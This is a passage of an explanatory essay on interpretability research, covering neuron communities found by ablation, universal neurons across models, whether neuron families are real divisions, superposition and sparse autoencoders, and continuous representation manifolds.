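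Removing a constant signal is unlikely to explain the result for the "an" group, because that would probably cause damage after many other words too. But we don't have such a detailed check for most communities. Replacing their activations with values from unrelated prompts would help distinguish specific information from a constant signal.

There is also some evidence that zero ablation is often a reasonable substitute for gentler methods, though the choice can matter for a particular model or group. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared it with mean ablation, which replaces each activation with its average. For neuron circuits that one attribution method selected, the average necessity score was 0.49 with both kinds of ablation. With another attribution method, it was 0.45 under mean ablation and 0.50 under zero ablation. The difference was larger in two Llama-3.2-3B models, where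 scores of 0.49 and 0.48 fell to 0.36 and 0.39.

### How many predictions do communities help to explain?

Communities of up to 128 neurons passed the tests on 10.3% of about 8.9 million held-out prompts. A prompt counts if a community accounts for the contribution of at least one layer, even if it doesn't fully explain the prediction. Coverage falls to 8.7% if a single community must account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% for twelve layers. Communities of up to 16 neurons cover 6.7% of prompts for at least one layer.

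In a smaller run on one million prompts, the real communities covered 9.94% of prompts and a random baseline covered 2.91%. To make the baseline, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, keeping the size of each community and the number of times each neuron appeared. The shuffled groups therefore still contained influential neurons. Their coverage suggests that some of the real communities' coverage comes from having influential neurons in the right layers, however they are grouped. The gap between the two figures is evidence that the groupings themselves matter.

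The same run shows why measuring influence as well as activation was important. When the researchers selected neurons by activation alone, coverage was 2.5% to 2.8%, slightly below the shuffled baseline. A neuron can be very active on a prompt and still have little effect on the next token.

This is a reason for caution about methods that group neurons by when they are active. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the neurons of Qwen2.5 models into 5 to 20 modules and sorts text samples into matching groups. Its algorithm favours modules that are strongly active on their own samples and penalises very uneven module sizes. Such modules can show which neurons are active on a topic, but those neurons need not jointly control a prediction or have the same response shape.

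The communities that Shilov and colleagues found have varied roles. A language model classified the 5,281 communities found at γ = 256 that passed on at least ten prompts. It assigned 42.3% to common phrases, such as "each other", and 3.7% to retrieval and computation, including arithmetic. Only 2.9% were assigned to grammar, but these covered 15.3% of the prompts covered by any classified community. The researchers warn that some labels may be wrong or too broad.

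They also acknowledge that their method can miss groups. It examines only the final token, so in "2+5=" it would miss neurons that process the 2 or the 5 earlier in the prompt. At each resolution, every neuron can belong to only one community, even if the model uses it for several jobs. Pooling the resolutions helps only partly. The results also depend on the prompts and on γ. The best single value of γ covers 5.7% of prompts, while all six together cover 10.3%. So a behaviour without a known community may still depend on a small group of neurons.

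### Comparing joint use with response shape

Shilov and colleagues did not test whether the neurons in a community have tuning curves of the same shape. The redundancy of the "an" group is not evidence that they do, because two neurons can promote the same words even if they respond to different properties of the prompt. Even if all six neurons did respond in the same way to "an", they might be duplicates rather than a family. Members of a family differ in some parameter, such as orientation in curve detectors, where a detector for curves at 0° cannot replace one for curves at 180°.

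In addition, the groups of neurons that work together might only partly overlap with the families that respond alike. On a given sum, the model uses neurons with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 together, although they belong to different families. A graph of joint influence should therefore link neurons across these families. Shilov and colleagues found an eight-neuron addition community in layers 18 and 19, and measuring the periods of its members would be a useful check.

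Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, grouped the same neurons from small networks in two ways. "Upstream" measures compared how the neurons responded to inputs, for example through the covariance of their activations. "Downstream" measures compared how they affected the network's output or error. Different upstream measures usually produced similar groups, as did different downstream measures, but the upstream groups had little in common with the downstream ones.

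This suggests we shouldn't expect groups based on influence to match groups based on responses. However, covariance, like plain correlation, can separate members of a family that prefer different inputs, so a test for families would need shifted correlation instead.

Arithmetic is a good place to start because we can measure each neuron's tuning curve over the total. For every pair of influential neurons, a researcher could compare their shifted correlation on fresh sums with their joint-influence z-score. If pairs with high z-scores also had unusually similar curves, joint use would help predict response shape. The controls should be pairs from the same layers with similar individual frequencies, since the number of shared prompts depends on both.

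Comparing pairs directly would also avoid forcing each neuron into one community or choosing a resolution. To compare complete sets of groups, researchers could use adjusted mutual information, which measures how well a neuron's group in one partition predicts its group in another, corrected for chance agreement. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) used it to compare grouping sparse-autoencoder features by how often they were active in the same stretch of text with grouping them by the similarity of their directions. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the result for shuffled labels. That rules out chance, but with about 16,000 features even modest agreement could be highly significant, so a study of neurons should also report how strong the agreement is.

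## Are families real divisions in the network or labels of convenience?

When Olah and his collaborators sorted the neurons of InceptionV1 by hand, they suspected that some of their families were real and others merely convenient. To settle which is which, a researcher first has to decide what "real" means. At least four properties could count:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Gap | Few neurons have responses in between those of the family and those of its neighbours |
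| Stability | Other stimuli and other clustering methods produce the same group |
| Recurrence | Independently trained networks contain the same group |
| Downstream use | The weights into later layers treat the members as versions of one detector |

Members of a family differ in a parameter, such as the angle of the curve they detect. Curve detectors could exist at every angle from 0° to 360° and still form one separate family. The gap between families therefore has to appear after the researcher removes the parameter, for example by shifting all the tuning curves until their peaks line up. Curve detectors should then form one tight cluster and line detectors another. If the layer also contained many detectors for slightly bent lines, the two clusters would merge, and the researcher would have to choose where to draw the border between the families.

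### Clusters in data that have none

K-means returns groups whether the data form separate clusters or a smooth continuum. Suppose 1,000 neurons differ only in the width of their tuning curves, and the widths are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With k = 2, k-means cuts the range at 0.5. This separates neurons at 0.49 and 0.51 but puts neurons at 0.01 and 0.49 together. The average silhouette score is 0.63 out of 1, which looks respectable. The groups are also stable, since a second run or a fresh set of stimuli would put the cut in about the same place, so stability alone doesn't show that there is a gap between them.

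A surrogate test compares the real silhouette score with scores from artificial data that contain no clusters. The researcher generates, say, 999 sets of artificial neurons with the same overall spread as the real ones and runs the whole clustering procedure on each set. This must include the choice of k, because trying many values gives more chances of a high score. In the example, evenly spread surrogates also score about 0.63, so the original score is not evidence of clusters. If half the neurons had widths between 0 and 0.2 and the other half between 0.8 and 1, the score would be about 0.92, far above the surrogates' scores.

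The answer depends on how the researcher makes the surrogates. Shuffling each stimulus's activations among the neurons is easy, but it destroys any relationship between stimuli. Suppose each neuron responds equally to two stimuli, so that plotting one response against the other puts the neurons on a diagonal line. Shuffling scatters them across a square, and a square cut in two has a lower silhouette score than a line cut in two. An unbroken line would therefore score higher than its surrogates and appear to contain clusters. A safer method is to fit a smooth continuum to the real data and draw the surrogates from that, because a continuum is the alternative the researcher is trying to rule out.

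### Do independently trained networks contain the same neurons?

In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks, one of their three "speculative claims". The family described in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* fits this claim well. It also appears in three other image classifiers, which would be unlikely if it were an accident of one training run.

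For language models, Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons in five GPT-2 models with the same design and training data but different random seeds, meaning that training started from different random weights. They took each neuron in one model and found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four. The best of many thousands of correlations can be fairly high by luck, so they also needed a baseline. For this, they replaced each layer's neurons with random mixtures, in which every new "neuron" is a weighted sum of the old ones, and found the best match among those. The mixtures hold roughly the same information as the original layer, so a neuron beats the baseline only if the other model has an individual neuron like it. Its score is

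excess correlation = average over the four models of (best match − best match among the mixtures)

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its average best match exceeded its average baseline by more than 0.5. For instance, a neuron with best matches of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8 and baselines of 0.3 passes, because 0.85 − 0.3 = 0.55.

In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed, a little over 1%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.16% in GPT2-small. Since the score is an average, a neuron could pass with three excellent matches and one poor one, but this seems uncommon. Among the universal neurons in GPT2-medium, the best and worst of the four matches differed by only 0.105 on average.

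Gurnee and colleagues then sorted the universal neurons with several hundred automatic tests. Each test splits the tokens by a yes-or-no property, such as whether a token contains a digit, and measures how much of the variance in the neuron's activation the split removes. A neuron with an activation of 1 on every token with a digit and 0 elsewhere would score 1, while a neuron that ignored digits would score about 0. They described six main types:

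| Type | What the neurons respond to | Possible parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One word or part of a word | The word |
| Alphabet | One letter and, less strongly, tokens that begin with it | The letter |
| Previous token | The token before the current one, such as a comma | The token |
| Position | The token's position in the text | Position |
| Syntax | A grammatical property, such as negation or a plural | None obvious |
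| Semantic | A topic or context, such as medical text | None obvious |

The alphabet neurons come closest to a strict family, because they share a pattern of responses and differ in the letter. Universal alphabet neurons exist for 18 of the 26 letters. Position is the only parameter in the table with a natural scale, but the position neurons follow different patterns along it, not one shared curve.

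These results show that particular neurons recur across models, but not that the borders between types recur. Gurnee and colleagues selected the universal neurons first and wrote the tests after inspecting many of them by hand. They did not cluster each model separately to see whether the same borders appeared. Some neurons that seem to be duplicates also differ under closer testing. For example, two neurons can respond to the same word but differ in how they respond when its letters appear at the start or in the middle of a longer word.

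However, matching neurons one by one can miss a family that recurs. Suppose two image classifiers each have ten curve detectors spaced 36° apart, but every detector in the second network prefers an angle 18° away from the nearest detectors in the first. If the tuning curves are bell-shaped and fall to 61% of their height 12° from the peak, the highest correlation between a detector in one network and a detector in the other is about 0.51. Subtracting even a small baseline from that correlation would put all ten detectors below the 0.5 threshold, although both networks contain the whole family.

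Gurnee and colleagues also found a regularity at the level of neuron types. From about the middle of GPT2-medium onward, a growing number of neurons raise the probability of a particular set of tokens, such as years. At the very end, many more neurons lower the probability of such a set. All five models follow this pattern closely, even though few of their individual neurons have a close match in the other models.

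### Replications in 2025 and 2026

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 Small models through training. About 4.7% of the neurons were universal a quarter of the way through and 5.7% three-quarters of the way through, and over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later checkpoints. This only partly replicates the earlier study, because both used GPT-2 models from the same Stanford research group. Nandan and colleagues also compared one model with each of the others separately and averaged the shares, so a neuron did not need a match in every model to count as universal.

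The final share of universal neurons depends heavily on the threshold. It rises to 11.3% when the threshold is 0.4 instead of 0.5, and falls to 2.4% at 0.6. These figures don't suggest a natural break between universal neurons and the rest. Nandan and colleagues also report that zeroing the universal neurons disrupted the models' predictions, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. The second result is surprising because those others make up roughly 94% of a network's neurons, and it needs independent confirmation. They did not study families, but suggest ablating families of universal neurons as future work.

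Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, searched much larger models, with up to 30 billion parameters for language and 5 billion for vision, and also compared models with different designs and training data. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most correlated neuron in the opposite model. The number of matches grows roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match is about a fifth as large. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend, which is good evidence that the pattern comes from training.

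As models grow, the matching neurons become more selective on average, and the others do not. Two averages can move apart without leaving a gap between the groups, however, and the mathematical model that Dravid and colleagues propose for this result contains no gap. It ranks features by importance and gives the feature at rank r a score for how cleanly a single neuron represents it:

s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1

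Features beyond rank r₀ score zero. A feature produces a matching neuron if its score reaches a threshold. With r₀ = 100, β = 2 and a threshold of 1.5, feature 63 passes with a score of 1.52, while feature 64 fails with 1.44. On this account, training reliably produces the recurring neurons, but researchers choose the cutoff that separates them from the rest.

### Continuous dimensions in place of families

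A layer can also be described by the properties that its neurons' responses vary with, without dividing the neurons into groups. Dey, Taylor and colleagues tried this on the first two layers of InceptionV1 in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020). They recorded every channel's activation at one random position in each of a million images, then applied independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for weighted sums of the activations that are as statistically independent as possible. Each weighted sum is a candidate tuning dimension. To interpret it, they generated images for a series of points along it and looked for a property that changed. Along one dimension in the first layer, for example, the stripes in a pattern of vertical edges became finer.

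The researchers first tried the method on 28 artificial edge filters that varied in frequency, angle and phase. ICA recovered all three properties, while principal component analysis, a more common technique, missed angle. In each of the two InceptionV1 layers, ICA with 16 components recovered all seven dimensions they expected: frequency, angle, phase and four colour contrasts.

Continuous dimensions can therefore capture the main properties that vary within the hand-made families. But this is weak evidence against the families. Dey and colleagues derived the expected dimensions from those same families and judged the matches by eye, which they acknowledge risks confirmation bias. ICA also returns 16 components when set to return 16, just as k-means returns k clusters. And they had no expected dimensions for several second-layer categories, such as the hatch and multicolour units, so they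 could not check whether dimensions account for those.

Families and dimensions are also compatible. Frequency, angle and phase are the parameters of one family, the edge filters, and its members can vary continuously along all three. Whether there is a gap depends on how many neurons lie between an edge filter and, say, a colour-contrast detector, which the study did not test. (A straight dimension is an awkward description of angle in any case, because angles run round a circle. Moving along one line can turn a horizontal edge into a vertical one, but covering every orientation takes two dimensions.)

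### The same dispute about visual neurons

Neuroscientists accept that the retina contains discrete functional cell types, but they disagree about whether the visual cortex does. Nellen and colleagues tested this with their clustering penalty, which pulls cells towards group centres during training. If discrete types exist, the penalty should make the groups more consistent between training runs without harming the network's predictions. Consistency should also peak when the number of groups equals the true number of types.

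They measured consistency with the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how often two runs agree, across every pair of cells, on whether the two cells belong in the same group. Identical groupings score 1, and chance-level agreement scores 0.

The first test of the method used retinal cells of known types from marmosets, a kind of small monkey. The index was 0.96 between runs, and the groups matched the known types almost perfectly, even for a type with only five cells in one of the retinas.

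The results were different in the visual cortex of mice. Nellen and colleagues tried from 5 to 60 groups in steps of five. The penalty roughly doubled the index compared with ordinary clustering, but the index had no clear peak at any number of groups. A stronger penalty produced cleaner-looking clusters in their plots, but the predictions got worse and the index stopped improving. At that point, the method was probably creating groups by erasing real differences between cells. They conclude that the area's excitatory neurons probably form a continuum with some local structure.

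The method's success in the retina makes the missing peak more convincing, because it shows that the method can recover types when they exist. But the mice saw only still grey-scale images, and types might emerge from other stimuli or from combining responses with anatomy and genetics. In the retina, that combination reveals finer types than responses alone. The result also doesn't establish whether an artificial network contains discrete families. Researchers could test this similarly by grouping its neurons into different numbers of clusters and checking whether agreement between different sets of stimuli peaks at a particular number.

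### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Even a group with a clear gap around it can have the wrong label. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation of a network's behaviour. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There is more than one way to do this:

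- (x or y) and not (x and y)
- (x and not y) or (y and not x)

If both inputs are true, the intermediate steps "x or y" and "x and y" are both true, while "x and not y" and "y and not x" are both false. The two formulas therefore describe different computations, although they always give the same answer.

Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. In the first, they checked every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 assignments of logic gates to neurons that were consistent with the neurons' activations. In the second, they took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. A placement passed if swapping activations between inputs changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had placements that passed, 159 in total.

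When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. They caution that these toy networks are very different from large language models, where the problem could be less severe.

The study bears on what family labels mean, although it did not involve families. A family label combines a measurement with an interpretation. The measurement, that certain neurons have tuning curves of the same shape at different settings, stays true whichever explanation of the network is right. The interpretation is a claim about what the network uses the neurons for, and other claims may pass the same ablation or keep-only test. For the addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, Feucht and colleagues located the answer subspace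 with a swapping test of the same general kind, so its success doesn't rule out another account of how those neurons compute the total.

Using different kinds of evidence can rule out more of the alternatives. The account of the curve detectors, for example, could have failed any of several different tests. Méloux and colleagues point out that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is to predict or control the network. A label that only helps researchers find their way around a layer can still be useful when several alternatives remain.

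In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models share an algorithm without identifying it, so they don't have to choose a label. They alter parts of each model that don't affect the task, then check whether its activations are more like those of its own altered versions than those of the other model. If they can't tell the models apart this way, the score is near 1. On a task with six known algorithms, the average score was 0.43 among the four based on sorting and 0.01 between those four and the two based on counting.

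Sun and Toneva measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's. This method could show that two networks compute something in the same way, but it can't show that they contain the same families of neurons, because linearly mixing all the neurons in a layer could destroy every family without reducing the measured similarity.

### Which families have which properties?

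No family has clear evidence for all four properties:

| Group | Gap | Stability | Recurrence | Downstream use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve detectors | No measurement | Photographs and drawings agree | Other vision models contain them | The clearest connections roughly follow the rotation rule |
| High-low frequency detectors | No measurement | Photographs and generated patterns agree | Three other classifiers contain them | Boundary detectors in the next layer combine them |
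| Periodic addition neurons | Six distinct periods among 28 neurons | Activations and output weights give the same groups | GPT-J has similar waves, but perhaps not separate groups | Unclear how later layers read them |
| GPT-2 neuron types | No measurement | Some near-duplicates differ on closer testing | Individual neurons match across seeds | No ablations by type |

The evidence for a gap is strongest for the periodic neurons, perhaps because arithmetic limits which frequencies are useful. In a network trained on remainders, a wave has to complete a whole number of cycles before the numbers start again, so a frequency between 3 and 4 would not help. In images, by contrast, a line can bend by any amount, so many families in vision may blend gradually into their neighbours. Even for the periodic neurons, the gap is uncertain, because neurons below the selection threshold may have other periods.

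The evidence that families recur is stronger than the evidence that a gap sets them apart, especially for the two vision families. Downstream use is harder to judge because researchers have traced only the strongest connections. It also needs its own test, because Lange and colleagues found that groups based on units' responses had little in common with groups based on their effects.

Which property matters depends on how someone uses the label. A researcher who predicts that a new image classifier will contain curve detectors needs the family to recur across networks, but doesn't need it to have a sharp boundary. Counting the curve detectors in that classifier requires a gap between them and other units, because otherwise the count depends on where the researcher draws the boundary.

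## Is the right unit a neuron, a family, a learned feature or a continuous surface?

When InceptionV1 processes a photograph of a curve at 50°, a researcher could say that the fifth-layer curve detector with the nearest preferred angle is highly active, or that activations across the layer's family of ten curve detectors peak near 50°. The researcher could also say that a feature learned by a sparse autoencoder is active, or that the layer's activations, plotted as one point in a space with an axis for each neuron, lie at the 50° mark on a ring.

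All four units can be used to accurately describe a network's response to the same photograph. The descriptions differ in length, in how well they predict the response to other inputs, and in what they allow a researcher to switch off.

### Circuits made of single neurons

Neurons are part of the original network, so finding them doesn't require training a second one, and ablating a neuron changes the original network, not an approximation of it. The usual objection is that explaining a behaviour takes far more neurons than learned features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B.

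They used sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". There were four kinds of sentence, some with a distracting noun between subject and verb, with 300 pairs of examples each for finding the circuit and 40 for testing it. The researchers ranked units by attribution, kept the top ones and replaced every other unit's activation with its average. They then measured m, the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong forms of the verb:

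faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m intact − m with nothing)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m intact − m with nothing)

If m is 5 in the intact model, 1 with every unit ablated, 4.6 with only the circuit and 1.4 without it, then faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9 and completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 and 0. (The name "completeness" is confusing, because a low score is good.)

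About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons (fewer than one in 2,000) came close to perfect on both measures, roughly matching circuits of SAE features.

Neurons had done worse in earlier comparisons for two reasons. The first was that researchers had often used a layer's output, after its weights have mixed the neurons together. Using the activations before that mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller. The second was the attribution method. Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a series of inputs between two examples. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which treats the network's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers and needs only one gradient. The tie therefore depends on the attribution method, and the main comparison uses only short template sentences with a choice between two verb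 forms. Arora and colleagues report that further results from two Gemma 2 models, with a different set of SAEs, support their conclusions.

A second experiment used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this one, the search returned 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's strength changed the model's top answer for five of the six. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named state capitals, but of other states. Rescaling just one "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

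### Superposition

Researchers turned away from single neurons mainly because of superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes it as the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its activation space has dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

Two neurons can hold three features in this way. Let the features' directions be 120° apart:

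a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only b is present, the two activations are −0.5 and 0.87. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction and adds the results. The total is 1 for b and −0.5 for a and c. A function then sets negative totals to zero, which leaves only b. If a and b are both present, their totals are 0.5 each and c's is −1, so the layer still picks out the right features, but with a weaker signal. If all three are present, every total is zero. The scheme therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series on interpretability, says that superposition can arise in training when the useful features are sparse in the data.

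In this example, the first neuron's activation changes with all three features, even if they are unrelated. Superposition therefore predicts polysemantic neurons, and for several years it was the leading explanation for them. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues, 2025) still held that recent evidence suggests networks encode features in superposition.

### Are most neurons clean after all?

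In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*, rejected that explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that he and his colleagues misread their own examples. He now thinks the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its response. This doesn't obviously explain the cat legs that *Zoom In* also listed. He also reinterprets the circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into dog neurons, because no later neuron reads the supposed combination.

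For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B. He counts the positive and negative halves of a neuron's range as separate "poles", and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that the figures depend on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as one job. The second choice is very flexible. He describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". Someone who knows that history would see one job that grew, but the label "iy" would not help them predict that the neuron responds to "do it yourself".

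In 2023, short explanations written by GPT-4 captured more than half the variance in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, or 1.7%. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, objects that going from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like improvement, which seems right because both the model and the standard changed. A fairer comparison keeps the model fixed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL and now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The standard is still different, because having one main meaning doesn't require a description to account for half the variance. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines single-meaning neurons too loosely. He also worries that knowing some of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete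 picture.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report harder tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few blocks of neurons. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks raised the model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) by 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using a neuron's description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is easier to reject than passages that resemble the neuron's usual inputs but don't activate it. In a stricter test, the second model predicted strong activations token by token. Substituting these predictions for an ablated neuron's activations repaired 73% of the damage that this method could have repaired.

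These sparsity figures come from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models to find how many neurons each must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 series, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed per token rose about twentyfold, so a researcher may have many more neurons to examine in a larger model.

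Part of the disagreement comes from describing neurons by their inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards "John". An automatic description of its inputs doesn't mention the name. In Shone and Dunlap's sample, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

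The argument for superposition may also be right about a different part of the model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the running total that layers read from and write to, but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the running total has far more need of compression. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, all 458,752 neurons write to a running total of 4,096 numbers, which is 112 neurons per number. This would explain why directions are unavoidable in the running total even if most neurons are easy to describe.

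### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to undo superposition by learning the directions. It turns a list of activations x into a longer list of feature activations f, then rebuilds x from them:

f = max(0, W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here W, b and c are learned numbers, and d₁, d₂ and so on are the features' directions. Training adjusts all of these to reduce

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

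The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second penalizes every active feature, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. For the two neurons above and the input (−0.5, 0.87), an SAE with the direction b in its list can rebuild the input exactly with one feature at strength 1. An SAE whose list contains only the four directions along the neurons' axes needs two features, with strengths that add up to 1.37. Over many inputs, training favors the list with the lower total loss.

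In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained SAEs on the first five layers of that network. In the fifth layer she used only the part with 5-by-5 filters, where the curve detectors are concentrated, and allowed eight features for every neuron. She then tested the features on drawn curves of many orientations and radii, as Cammarata and his colleagues had done with the neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to orientations at which no neuron's response peaked, so the best-studied family of all was incomplete when only neurons were counted.

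Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves at two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three features: one for each orientation and one that responded to both. With a higher penalty λ, the maximum activation of the combined feature fell while those of the single-orientation features rose. This is consistent with Gorton's suspicion that the combined feature was a failure of the SAE. It also shows that the list of features depends on a setting the researcher chooses. She calls the paper "a very early report" and offers examples without a systematic count.

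Learned features also do better than neurons in tests with people. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues ran three online experiments with 481 participants (*Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, 2024, revised March 2026). The units were either neurons from two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, or features found in them by dictionary learning, the group of methods that includes SAEs. Participants had to recognise what the images that most activated a unit had in common, and identify the same pattern in new images. They did this more reliably for learned features in all three experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet50 was more interpretable than VGG16, but only when the researchers compared learned features.

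This is consistent with Cammarata, since neurons could be fairly clear and features even clearer. It is evidence against treating the neuron as the best unit for a human reader, at least in those two networks. But the participants saw images that strongly activate a unit, and their success doesn't show that the network uses the pattern they recognised.

### What the dictionary gets wrong

An SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, and nobody has a description of the part it misses. Arora and colleagues followed the usual practice of letting an SAE circuit include this leftover part as one of its units, so part of such a circuit can be unexplained. SAEs can also find tidy features in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and can score reasonably well on the common summary metrics there. Those scores alone therefore can't show that a feature reflects something learned.

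The extra training doesn't always help in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than keyword search.

The most serious problem for counting features is splitting. A larger dictionary often replaces one feature with several narrower ones, so the number of features depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose. Some splitting is harmless, like replacing "dog" with a list of breeds. But when the underlying property is continuous, it can always be divided more finely, so there is no final list of features.

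### Curves and surfaces

To see how a family relates to a continuous surface, return to the three invented curve detectors that together determined a curve's angle θ and strength s. Their activations are

A = s(1 + cos θ), B = s(1 + sin θ), C = s(1 − cos θ)

With s fixed at 1, plotting A against B as the angle changes gives a circle of radius 1 around (1, 1). Each neuron's preferred angle is the angle at which the circle reaches furthest along that neuron's axis. A fourth detector would add an axis to the plot, but the points would still form a single loop because only the angle varies. If the strength varies too, the loops for different values of s form a cone in the space of A, B and C. On this view, the network represents the cone, and the response of each neuron in the family gives the position of a point on the cone along one axis.

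Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* collects examples from recent research. In language models, weekdays and months form loops, and historical years form a smooth curve. In image models, colours lie on smooth surfaces arranged by hue, saturation and lightness.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, describes another of these curves, which represents the number of characters in a line of text. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens, which vary in length, so it has to keep a count of characters that it never sees directly. They found that the count lies on a curve in a small number of dimensions. Each learned feature covers a range of counts, so together the features form something very like a family. Attention then twists the curve to compare the count with the width of the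 line. That step is fairly easy to describe as a movement of one curve, but would be hard to describe as an operation on a list of separate features.

A dictionary cuts such a curve into pieces because of its price on activity. Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and the SAE has features spaced evenly around it. A point exactly on a feature's direction costs 1. A point halfway between two features needs both, and the strengths add up to 1/cos(half the spacing):

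| Features on the circle | Spacing | Total strength needed halfway between two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.41 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.08 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 1.02 |

Four features already rebuild every point perfectly. Adding more doesn't reduce the error, but it does reduce the sparsity penalty, so an SAE with spare capacity will keep adding them. Each new feature lowers the penalty by less than the one before, but the reduction never reaches zero. For a line of up to 80 characters, a small dictionary might have ten features that each cover about eight counts, and a larger one might have forty that each cover two, but neither ten nor forty is the true number of features.

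Gorton's result can therefore be read in two ways. The new curve detectors might be real, separate features that the network stores in superposition, for instance in the neurons that respond to two orientations. Or the neurons might represent a continuous ring, which a dictionary with eight features per neuron divides more finely than ten detectors can. Training SAEs of several sizes would help decide between the two. If the number of curve features levels off, that supports the first reading. If it keeps growing and the tuning curves keep narrowing, the ring is the better description.

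The surface also has weaknesses. It needs a variable, and many things a model represents have none. For example, the neuron for "John" doesn't lie between neurons for two neighbouring names. Finding a smooth curve also doesn't show that the network uses it, because averaging activations at each value of a quantity will trace a smooth curve whenever they change gradually with that quantity. Language models represent months on a circle, for instance, but Llama-3.1-8B doesn't use that circle to add them.

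A good test of a surface is to edit the network's activations along it and compare the results with edits along a straight line. If the months form a circle, moving around it from January to July should take the network through the months in between, while a straight line goes through the centre, which is equally far from all twelve. If only the path around the circle produces sensible intermediate answers, the curve plays a role in the network's computation and isn't just an artifact of the plot.

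### What the family keeps, and what it loses

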